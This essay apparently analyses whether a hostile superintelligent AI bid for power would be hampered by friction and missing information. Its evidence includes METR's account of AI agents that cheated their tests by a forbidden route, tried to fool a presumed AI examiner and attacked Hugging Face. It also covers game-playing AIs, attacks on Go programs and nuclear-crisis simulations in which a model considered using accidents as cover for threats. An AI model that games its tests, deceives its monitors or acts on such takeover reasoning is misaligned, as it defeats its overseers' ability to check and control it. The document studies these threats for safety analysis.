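Communication improves, though by less than Patel expects. The agents often understood messages that were too terse for an outsider to follow, and METR suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. But their board soon became clogged. By the second evening its main listing had grown to 14 megabytes, and one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent invented mailboxes again, apparently without knowing of the first, and the idea took roughly eight more hours to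 start spreading. Patel's copies would have far better channels, but an AI on the run might not, since its opponents could cut or watch its connections.

Friction from local knowledge is harder to remove. The economist Friedrich Hayek, on whom Watts draws, argued that no central planner can gather all the knowledge an economy runs on, because it is spread among millions of people and much of it concerns particular places and moments. Copies begin with the same knowledge, but within an hour one has learned that a server has failed and another that a delivery is late. They can share this knowledge with little effort. For example, when a new agent arrived on the board with the same test as the board's founder, the founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over.

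Somebody still has to read what the copies write. Suppose a million copies each write one page of notes an hour and can each read a thousand. Each copy could read at most a thousandth of what the others write. The AI would need summaries, or ranks of copies that each read a part, and both would lose detail, as a human staff's reports do.

The agents handled missing information well in some cases and badly in others. In one case, a shared file vanished while its owner was silent, and a teammate with a spare copy couldn't tell whether the owner was gone. The teammate checked how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal and took their silence for consent. A third found that someone had changed work it had asked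 everyone to leave alone, and did not know whether the change was reckless or hostile.

### False reports without frightened messengers

Copies have less reason to lie than Putin's frightened informants, but they can still mislead one another. Several agents on the board set up automatic alarms, tripped them by accident, and had to apologise for the confusion. Another posted under the wrong agent's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted response. Copies can't recognise one another by face or voice, so the agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

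The AI agents METR used to read the transcripts made errors closer to the false reports of human armies. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. Such errors can mislead a commander as badly as a frightened subordinate's lies. METR warns that its AI analysts often took on the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. METR noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out, partly because the analysts were copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. That uncertainty applies to every detail of the incident, including those that support the pessimists.

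### When each copy has its own task

Shulman's copies share a goal that concerns the world, such as keeping their government in power. But a goal can also refer to whoever holds it. Two copies, each told to complete its own task, have different goals, just as two soldiers who each want to survive do. Identical training does not prevent this difference and may even guarantee it.

Agents on the message board showed both kinds of behaviour. The agent that first proposed one line of self-sacrificing experiments prepared one itself, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it decided the experiment endangered its own test for too little benefit. Many other agents did work from which they could not benefit. METR saw no sign of agents holding back to benefit from others' work.

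This cooperation is impressive, but it was an easy test of loyalty. Nearly all the agents wanted the same information, since they faced the same kind of test and the same scoring. METR's AI analysts looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scoring system, while 21 spoke of helping their peers or the group. Several of the agents that volunteered to sacrifice themselves believed they had already been disqualified, so they thought they had little to lose. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their helpfulness.

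Agents that work for different people would find it harder to act together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies some failures that arise only when agents serve separate people or organisations, hold private information, or work in separate computing environments. Copies of a popular model fit this description, since they work for millions of customers. To act together against people, they would have to put a common aim ahead of those jobs. Pessimists can reply that the July agents did something like this within hours, without anyone asking them to, though optimists can answer that those agents joined forces only because it served their separate jobs.

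### The price of sameness

Within hours of setting up their board, the agents had worked out the answers to their tests by a forbidden route. They thought the answers alone were useless, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that another AI would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended route. OpenAI was running no such check, and the answers would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this nonexistent examiner, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. A group of people might have made the same mistake, but a more varied group is more likely to include someone who doubts what everyone else believes.

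In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues found a related weakness in a more controlled setting. They had small teams of AI models debate questions on finance, medicine, ethics and other subjects over several rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the researchers studied the 3,211 of these that went beyond one round. Teams made up of one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, as Patel would expect. But they more often failed to recover from an error, perhaps because every member had the same blind spot.

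Pitre and colleagues found at least one mistake in 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates. The failed teams stood out because they did not correct themselves. Teams stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones. The models were small or middling by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence about a superintelligence, though the advantage and the weakness of single-model teams may well have the same cause.

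Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two different models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors should match a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so for the more accurate models. More capable systems might therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes giving several agents the same step and going by their consensus, which filters out one agent's random slip but not an error that they all make.

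Defenders could exploit flaws that identical copies share. If people held one copy of a hostile AI, they could test it repeatedly until they found something that reliably deceived it, and the same thing would probably deceive the others. Capturing one soldier doesn't expose a human army in this way. How much such common-cause failures would lower a plan's chance of success depends on how many of its steps share the flaw.

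Copies can learn from one another's losses, however. When one agent tried a dangerous experiment and stopped responding, the others took about ten minutes to conclude that the loss was permanent and warn everyone not to repeat the experiment. Copies also don't always act alike. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined the attack, but METR found one that judged it malicious and decided to stay out. A single copy could do a great deal of damage to a secret plot if it reached the same judgment and told someone.

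The agents also depended on the same computers. Around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once. By early that day, all 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone, and activity on the board fell sharply. METR doesn't know why but suspects an outside process shut them down.

### Work that can be checked

Large teams of copies should do best on tasks where something outside the team can check whether their answers are correct. Suppose 10,000 agents spend four days looking for a mathematical proof, roughly a century of work for one agent, and a computer checks every proof they propose. Thousands of the agents could follow bad ideas, or report progress they had not made, without spoiling the result, because the checker would reject false proofs and the team would need only one correct one. Under those conditions, most of the friction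 inside an organisation wastes computing time but does little other harm.

The agents on the message board did correct themselves when events could prove them wrong. Their computing environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and an early theory was that they were short of memory. Other agents reported restarts without any shortage, and the theory lost support. When another agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts and none came, the others quickly dismissed its reasoning. The belief in the examiner was much harder to test because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others its score.

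The debates that Pitre and colleagues ran suggest that it isn't enough for an answer to be checkable in principle, because someone still has to check it. When most of a team started out wrong, the team still reached the right answer about 60% of the time on medical questions but only 11% of the time on ethical ones, which are harder to settle with evidence. On financial calculations, which are easy to verify, the figure was just 20%. Giving the teams access to documents cut their failure rate on two other sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing team size from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

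Patel accepts a version of this point. Even a fully automated firm would need profits and losses to judge whether its plans were working, and a firm that grew too large might lose touch with the market. A takeover attempt would have no such regular measure of success. The AI could easily check whether a payment had arrived, but it would also need to know whether a bribed official was only pretending to cooperate, or whether its developers had noticed something and were keeping quiet. A thousand copies could each offer an opinion on that, but the same training would have shaped them all. The July agents misjudged for days how closely anyone was checking their work, which is what an AI in hiding would most need to know.

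## Whether better inference sees through concealment and deception

An AI that wanted to know how closely people were watching it would have to infer the answer from evidence. How well it could do that depends on why it doesn't already know. Ignorance in a conflict has at least four causes:

1. Someone has recorded the fact, but nobody has noticed it.
2. Evidence of the fact exists, but it is hard to pick out from the noise, meaning all the irrelevant evidence around it.
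3. An opponent has concealed the fact or planted false evidence about it.
4. The fact does not exist yet, because the opponent has not made a decision.

Greater intelligence should help a great deal with unnoticed records and noise, less with deliberate deception, and very little with decisions that nobody has made yet.

### Clues that nobody has put together

The American military had a correct record of the school in Minab, but the people choosing targets never saw it. AI systems are already very good at connecting scattered clues like this. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public.

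Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote a text only if it had probably seen the author's other writing in training. Another model, Opus 5.5, identified who wrote 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but none of 91 stories by unknown authors. Extra reasoning helped most when the model knew an author slightly. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it knew only a little, but only from 88% to 89% for users it knew very well.

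Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News. The users had publicly linked their profiles to their real names, but the researchers removed those links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. People who had tried to stay anonymous would have been harder to find. Lermen and colleagues note that the agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, so its main advantage was being cheap enough to use on everyone.

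Reasoning still helped in a separate test, in which a program matched forum accounts to professional profiles and had to be right 99% of the time. It found 4.4% of the matches by searching for similar profiles, and 45.1% when a model also reasoned about the best candidates. Photographs can also reveal where people have been. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which OpenAI's o3 model was much more accurate than non-experts at working out where privacy-sensitive pictures were taken.

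These results support the pessimists, since people who rely on nobody bothering to look would have little protection from an AI. They also show that inference needs evidence, so an official who wrote nothing down and told nobody would be in the same position as the 91 unknown authors.

### Signals and noise

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 was a complete surprise, even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages and the embassy in Tokyo was sending home excellent analysis. Watts draws on a 1962 study by Roberta Wohlstetter, who concluded that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. The picture lacked only the date of the attack, a precise list of targets and a correct estimate of how desperate and daring the Japanese were.

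Wohlstetter blamed noise for the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. Earlier false alarms had dulled people's reactions, commanders in Hawaii were worried about sabotage, and the prevailing theory was that Japan would attack Siberia. People noticed the evidence that fitted what they already expected. An AI that read every message and weighed each theory fairly might well have raised the alarm, though it would still have had to guess the date and targets, which were missing from the intelligence.

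The surprise in the Philippines had a different cause. News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, but American commanders did not think an immediate air attack was possible. They correctly believed that all six of Japan's large carriers were busy at Pearl Harbor, but they were wrong to think that Japanese fighters could not reach them from Formosa. Their conclusion followed from these beliefs, so a cleverer commander would have reached it too, unless something had led her to doubt the figure for the fighters' range.

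In 1990, Kuwait's leaders were unwilling to believe that Iraq would invade. The Americans gave them secret photographs of Iraqi forces massing on the border. Yet the day before the invasion, the emir and his top officials were still convinced that Saddam Hussein was bluffing and that they could buy him off, as they had in earlier crises. An AI might be less attached to a comforting theory, but the photographs showed only where the troops were, not what Saddam meant to do with them.

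The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that the leaders who use intelligence cause more of the worst failures than the people who collect or analyse it. If so, an AI that did its own analysis and made its own decisions would avoid a common source of surprise. But Betts also thought some failures were inevitable, partly because an intelligence service that warns more readily will also raise more false alarms.

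Suppose an enemy prepares to attack on one day in a thousand. An analyst detects the preparations 99% of the time, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, she will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten out of eleven will be false. If she could make false alarms ten times rarer without missing more attacks, about half of her alarms would be true. Better inference could therefore lead people to act on warnings they would otherwise ignore. How much inference could improve depends on how different preparations for an attack look from an ordinary exercise.

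### The search for hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear-armed states have spent decades trying to find one another's missile submarines, so this search is a good test of what better inference could achieve. The evidence so far suggests that it would help only modestly without better sensors. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examines the technologies expected to expose submarines and finds that only AI analysis of sounds from underwater microphones can improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual gains and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent.

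*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that, in most of the areas it covers, climate change is shortening the range at which a submarine can be heard. An AI can separate the sound of a faint engine from the noise of waves and whales, but only if enough of that sound reaches a microphone.

Others expect much faster progress. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the last century. Asia Times cites Chinese articles claiming that a new system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also quotes two analysts from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, who point out that this would take several layers of connected sensors.

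*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that such sensors are coming. In some conditions, radar satellites can spot the wake of a moving submarine. In clear weather, satellite lasers could find even a stationary one down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then have to follow it. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept countries from building these systems, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. OpenAI has published a similar thought experiment, in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so that the next decade brings as much progress as a century would have at the old rate.

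Pimpale and Sanchez disagree more about what people will build than about inference. In Pimpale's scenario, AI exposes submarines by helping a country build huge numbers of satellites and drones, which collect data that nobody has today. A superpower could build these openly, but a rogue AI would need to control a country's industry or the sensors that the country had already built.

Missile launchers on land are easier to find. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes how Israel hunted down Iran's mobile launchers during its 2025 air campaign. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and the next waves only tens. The campaign shows that a capable enemy can find launchers even when they move around. But if the missiles in those later waves had carried nuclear warheads, finding most of the launchers would not have been nearly enough.

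### Secrets and lies

A deceiver, unlike noise, adapts to the person listening. In 1944 the Allies ran Operation Fortitude to make Germany believe that the main invasion of France would come near Calais and that any landing in Normandy was a diversion. They invented an army in south-east England, gave it dummy equipment and radio traffic, and had double agents report on it to Germany. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings.

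The German analysts' main problem was false data, though the lie also fitted what many of them already expected. A better analyst might have asked why the invented army never did anything that led to deaths or could not be faked. Lies have to be consistent with one another and with every fact the enemy can observe, so an AI that could check many independent sources would be difficult to fool. But nearly everything the Germans heard from inside Britain came through people the British controlled. Even a perfect reasoner should not change her mind because of evidence that would look the same whether a story was true or false.

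A cipher called the one-time pad provably hides everything about a message except its length, however intelligent the eavesdropper is. The sender combines each letter of the message with a letter from a secret random key, which is as long as the message and never reused. If an eavesdropper intercepts four encrypted letters, one possible key turns them into STAY, another turns them into MOVE, and both keys are equally likely. The same is true of every other four-letter message, so the eavesdropper can't work out from the letters which one was sent.

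Pessimists can reply that people rarely use ciphers perfectly. In the 1940s, Soviet staff reused pages of cipher key that should have been unique, and American codebreakers managed to read parts of the messages. Even a perfect cipher doesn't hide who is writing to whom, or when, and either the writer or the reader may leave an unencrypted copy where others can find it.

Still, some secrets last. Watts notes that Iraq prepared in December 1990 to use biological weapons, and that the coalition learned of this only when some of Saddam's closest associates defected in 1995. If the Iraqis had destroyed the documents and everyone involved had died without talking, nobody would ever have found out.

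### Decisions that nobody has made

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an AI is trying to match an opponent who chooses at random, with equal chances. If the AI shows heads with probability p, its chance of winning is

p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2.

The answer is the same for every value of p, so a superintelligence would win no more often than a child. This is the simplest case of Weisiger's point that an opponent who stays unpredictable can beat even a perfect intelligence much of the time.

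People are bad at being random, however. When they try to make up a series of coin tosses, they usually switch between heads and tails too often, and a program that notices the pattern can win more than half of the games. If an opponent shows heads 60% of the time, always showing heads wins 60% of the games. Defenders could avoid this by tossing a real coin, and programs that play poker and Stratego deliberately randomize their moves. But armies and governments can seldom leave a decision to chance. Most of their options are bad, and supplies, geography and politics rule out many of the rest. An AI could often guess what they would do by working out what made sense.

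A superintelligent adversary that saw through deception could still predict wrongly, because people change their minds. Watts reports that the Arab states are now thought to have called off an attack on Israel at the last moment in May 1973. A spy who knew their plans perfectly would have predicted a war that didn't happen. They attacked in October, and the false start made the real attack harder to foresee. Watts also cites Hayek's observation that people discover much of what they know only while making plans. An official may not know whether she would shut down a valuable AI system until she has to decide.

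An AI doesn't always need to know what an official will decide, though. In matching pennies, each player has to bet on the other's choice, but an AI might find a plan that works whether or not the official decides to act. The mathematical limit therefore protects people only where the AI has to depend on a choice that they can leave undecided.

### A thin edge

Financial markets show the value of better inference when most of the evidence is noise. Traders quickly exploit any obvious pattern, so the patterns that remain are faint. Quantitative hedge funds such as Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund look for small statistical advantages and use them repeatedly.

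A trader who is right 51% of the time, and wins or loses the same amount on each bet, has only about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 bets but about a 98% chance after 10,000. She can become rich without ever being able to predict the next bet with much confidence.

An AI could use a slight predictive advantage in the same way if it could make many small bets and survive its losses. It might earn money like this, or try many ways of persuading people when a failed attempt does it no harm. But if a single failure would expose the AI and lead people to switch it off, being right 51% of the time would be almost useless. Pessimists can reasonably reply that most of what an AI needs to know would be far easier to predict than a share price. That is probably true of whether a delivery will arrive, but less true of how a frightened government will react.

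### Feeding an AI false data

Opponents of a system that learns from data have a reason to corrupt that data. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 Australian defence study, sums up AI's military usefulness as "find and fool", because AI is very good at finding hidden objects but easy to fool. In two examples Hughes gives from older systems, a few strips of tape made a driverless car misread a stop sign as a speed limit, and dabs of paint made an algorithm classify a toy-sized turtle as a rifle. Today's models are much more capable, so these tricks are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Fortitude is better evidence, because it didn't depend on the Germans failing to recognise a tank.

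Defenders are already developing new ways to hide. *GeoCloak* (2026) uses AI to alter the background clues that reveal where someone took a photograph, while preserving what the picture means. TechRadar lists ways for submarines to avoid detection, including imitating the sounds of marine life and sending out drones as decoys. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that AI may help those who hide at least as much as those who search. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the American military to use AI for deception.

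The AI could deceive people too, and probably more skilfully. But while it still ran on their computers, it might have no independent way to check whether an unguarded server was a real mistake or a trap.

Defenders can't count on false data having the effect they want, though. The July agents mistakenly believed there was an examiner, and this led them to attack Hugging Face rather than behave.

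## What AIs that master poker, StarCraft, Diplomacy and Stratego show

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and Stratego players can't see which enemy piece is the flag. Programs now beat the best humans at both games, so hidden information alone doesn't stop a machine from winning. The matches also show how much skill helps when much of the evidence is missing, which is hard to measure in a war.

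### Winning without predicting the opponent

In matching pennies, a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a safe strategy of this kind, called an equilibrium. In poker, this strategy specifies how often to bet, call or fold with each hand, including how often to bluff.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues explain in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) why an equilibrium strategy can make money at poker. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, and every move does equally well against it, so no move is a mistake. In poker, many moves lose money against an equilibrium player who isn't trying to exploit them, and such moves are hard to avoid. A program can therefore beat people without knowing their habits. This weakens Weisiger's point about unpredictable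 opponents, because unpredictability protects only defenders who also avoid bad moves.

A program approximates an equilibrium by playing against itself a huge number of times and shifting towards the choices that would have done better, until it can gain little by changing further. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, combined this self-play with search. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how the program first computed a blueprint strategy for a simplified version of poker. As a hand developed, the program worked out the rest of it in finer detail, taking account of all the cards the opponent might hold. A third part of the program improved the blueprint during the match.

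In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four top specialists and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the computing behind Libratus at over 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 years on a single processor core.

Its successor, Pluribus, played against five opponents at once. An equilibrium offers no guarantee against several opponents, but the method still worked. According to Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers built Pluribus with Facebook, it played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands without adapting to any of them. In Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Brown says that elite professionals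 hope to beat weaker players by roughly this much.

### One hand or many

Even an excellent player's edge is small compared with the luck in a single hand. Suppose the result of one hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. Over n hands, expected winnings grow in proportion to n, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of n. Pluribus's chance of being ahead is then roughly

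Φ(0.048 × √n / 10),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives about 50% after one hand, 68% after 10,000 and 94% after 100,000. On this assumption, chip counts alone would have proved little in the 10,000-hand match. The researchers used a statistical method that removes much of the luck, which cut the standard error from about 100 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 25.

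The edge is much larger against weaker players. Provost and colleagues set language models and some very simple programs against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. Applying the same standard deviation to their results gives a rough comparison:

| Match | Edge per 100 hands, in big blinds | Ahead after 1 hand | After 100 hands | After 10,000 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus against professionals | 4.8 | 50% | 52% | 68% |
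| GTO Wizard AI against GPT-5.3 | 16 | 51% | 56% | 95% |
| GTO Wizard AI against GPT-4 | 136 | 55% | 91% | over 99% |
| GTO Wizard AI against random play | 285 | 61% | over 99% | over 99% |

A bid for power would involve thousands of decisions, so it seems comparable to playing many hands of poker, which favors the better player. Pessimists can add that officials facing their first AI takeover would be beginners, more like GPT-4 at poker than like the professionals. But the better player, like the trader who is right 51% of the time, has to survive the losses along the way. Both sides in Provost and colleagues' tests got a full stack of chips before every hand, so a loss never put them out of the game. An AI that people had caught and switched off would not get another chance.

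Under the standard formula for a gambler's risk of ruin, a player who starts with B big blinds and wins m per hand on average, with standard deviation s, has a probability of about exp(−2mB/s²) of eventually going broke against opponents with unlimited money. With Pluribus's edge, the risk is about 91% for a player who starts with 100 big blinds and under 1% for one who starts with 5,000. With the edge GTO Wizard AI had over random play, the risk is only 0.3% with 100 big blinds. A small advantage over humans would therefore be of little use to an AI that could survive only a few losses, but an enormous advantage might be enough even for an AI with few resources.

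Weak players can also limit their losses by refusing to play. In poker, GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could. Similarly, people might do better to keep an AI away from important systems than to try to outplay it there, as long as the AI couldn't gain much while they refused to compete.

### Forty hidden pieces

A player in two-player Texas hold'em can have any of 1,326 hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, far too many for the methods that worked in poker. DeepNash, a program Google DeepMind published in 2022, learned Stratego through self-play, but the best humans remained stronger despite a research effort that cost millions of dollars.

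In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) closed that gap with a program called Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. One of its neural networks learned through self-play to propose moves and estimate who was winning. Another learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player could see. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays its main options forward under each, and shifts towards the moves that turn out best, all without determining the actual arrangement.

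Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew four and lost one. The format favoured Niemeijer, who knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. These results are good evidence that a huge amount of hidden information doesn't necessarily protect even an expert. They also confirm that some luck remains, since playing Stratego well requires so much randomness that good players beat top players more often than in chess.

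In StarCraft II, speed also matters, because players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They can see only part of the map. A program can click far faster than any person, so DeepMind limited how fast its program AlphaStar could act. In 2019, AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, the top rank in online play. The limit makes this result better evidence about strategy, but a hostile AI wouldn't accept one where its machines could act faster.

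### Talking to allies and enemies

Seven players compete for control of Europe in the board game Diplomacy. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, linked a language model to a planner. The planner predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero played at a human level, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that attributes its success mainly to its strategy rather than its messages. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about machine persuasion than they first seem.

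Meta also built Diplodocus for a version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that it once moved into an Austrian home centre early in a game, which players often treat as an act of war. Zijlstra thinks experienced players could improve their average results by copying one of its strategies, but he hates the idea of throwing away a promising game to do so. An AI without this human reluctance would be free to use the strategy.

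Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose language models at Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, but the game rejected 6–14% of orders as invalid. These are errors in carrying out a plan, like sending a unit to the wrong place in a human army. Better instructions helped a great deal, and one small model went from winning three games in ten to nine in ten after the researchers told it to attack more.

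In a separate test, a model playing Turkey tried to win over rivals who all considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. But every target was a copy of the same small model, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would sway people.

### Language models at the poker table

Specialised programs have mastered poker, but general-purpose models have not, at least in tests from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.3, the best of the models that Provost and colleagues tested, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, which was less than three years older, lost 136. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands. It also randomised too little. For example, when it re-raised before the shared cards appeared, an opponent could infer that it held one of the strongest hands.

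Li and colleagues suspected that the models had learned enough about poker but applied the wrong idea at the wrong moment. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described different cards and concluded that it had nothing. Much of the weakness was easy to repair. The researchers wrote a program that read the situation correctly, supplied advice from human experts and ruled out unreasonable moves. It cut GPT-5.5's losses against GTO Wizard AI from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17 to 8.7.

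Other contests show how uneven these abilities are. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played 900,000 hands of poker against one another. GPT-5.2 finished well ahead. Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker but came first at chess and at Werewolf, a game of deception and group discussion. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 short tournaments. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips but finished first in only 14 of the 50.

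*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) looked more directly at errors under fog of war. Fifteen models played a small strategy game where each had to destroy an enemy base it couldn't always see. About 58% of their illegal actions came from mistakes about the state of the game or what the fog hid. Ricci recorded only 54 matches, and stronger models have appeared since. These contests show that AIs can suffer friction, but they give no reason to expect the same error rates from a superintelligence.

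### Fooling a superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information, and its best programs are far stronger than any human. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat KataGo, one of the strongest, in more than 97% of games. Their program didn't play Go well. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and wrongly evaluate it as safe from capture. The method also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

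Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The new version stopped losing to the original attacker, but after further training, the attacker won up to 92% of games against it.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender each learned to beat the other. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against the final defender, using less than 5% as much computing as had gone into training that defender.
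- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and variants of the same attack beat it too.

Searching longer helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. Another attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that did 65,536 steps of search per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only opponents with the same blind spots may never discover them. Amateur players easily learn to defend against the trick.

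The attacks on KataGo are some of the best evidence for the optimists, because they show that an AI can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that ordinary people can exploit. But they don't provide a plan for defence. The attackers trained against frozen copies of their targets and could query those copies as often as they liked. People would need similar access to a hostile AI, and the flaw they found would have to matter in the real conflict. KataGo also couldn't work out why it was losing and retrain itself during a match, whereas a superintelligence might do so if it survived the first loss.

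### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) deliberately added friction to a game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more aggressive one. Payne meant this to represent miscommunication, technical failure or unauthorised action.

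Accidents occurred in 86% of the matches. This is a poor measure of how accident-prone AIs are, because it depends mostly on odds that Payne chose. At a 15% risk each, a dozen nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident about 86% of the time.

Payne writes that neither side could distinguish an accident from intent, but under the rules of the simulation, the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended, so only its opponent had to guess. Claude identified this advantage, reasoning that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. An accident can thus increase the opponent's uncertainty more than one's own, which is an example of relative friction.

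Accidents could also undo a model's attempt at restraint. GPT-5.2 twice chose an extreme action just short of all-out nuclear war, and both times an accident turned it into all-out war. The models often predicted each other's behaviour well, but their predictions failed badly when a deadline changed how an opponent behaved. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2's earlier restraint might hide a coming strike, but it predicted restraint anyway and lost.

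In 21 games, no model made a concession, even when it was losing. This may be a quirk of these models or of Payne's setup. If a more capable AI behaved the same way, though, its bid for power could fail because of friction and still be disastrous for people.

### What carries over to a real conflict

Sokota and colleagues think practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems, if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Their simulator ran millions of steps per second and followed the rules of Stratego exactly. A superintelligence could recreate these conditions for some kinds of work. It could practise on a copy of a computer program as often as it liked, because the copy behaves almost exactly like the original. It could also rehearse negotiations with simulated officials, but if they behaved differently from the real ones, more practice would make it better at negotiating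 with the simulations rather than with the real officials. Even simplified battles are difficult for AI. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, finds that AI systems that do well in simple scenarios often fall short in complex wargames.

Fixed rules are harder to recreate. Poker players can't add cards to the deck or bring in allies, but governments can pass emergency laws, disconnect networks and ask other countries for help. An AI could do as much of its preparation as possible in areas where the rules rarely change, such as mathematics or engineering. But it couldn't stop people from changing the rules elsewhere unless it already had power over those people. It might also misunderstand the rules, as the July agents did.

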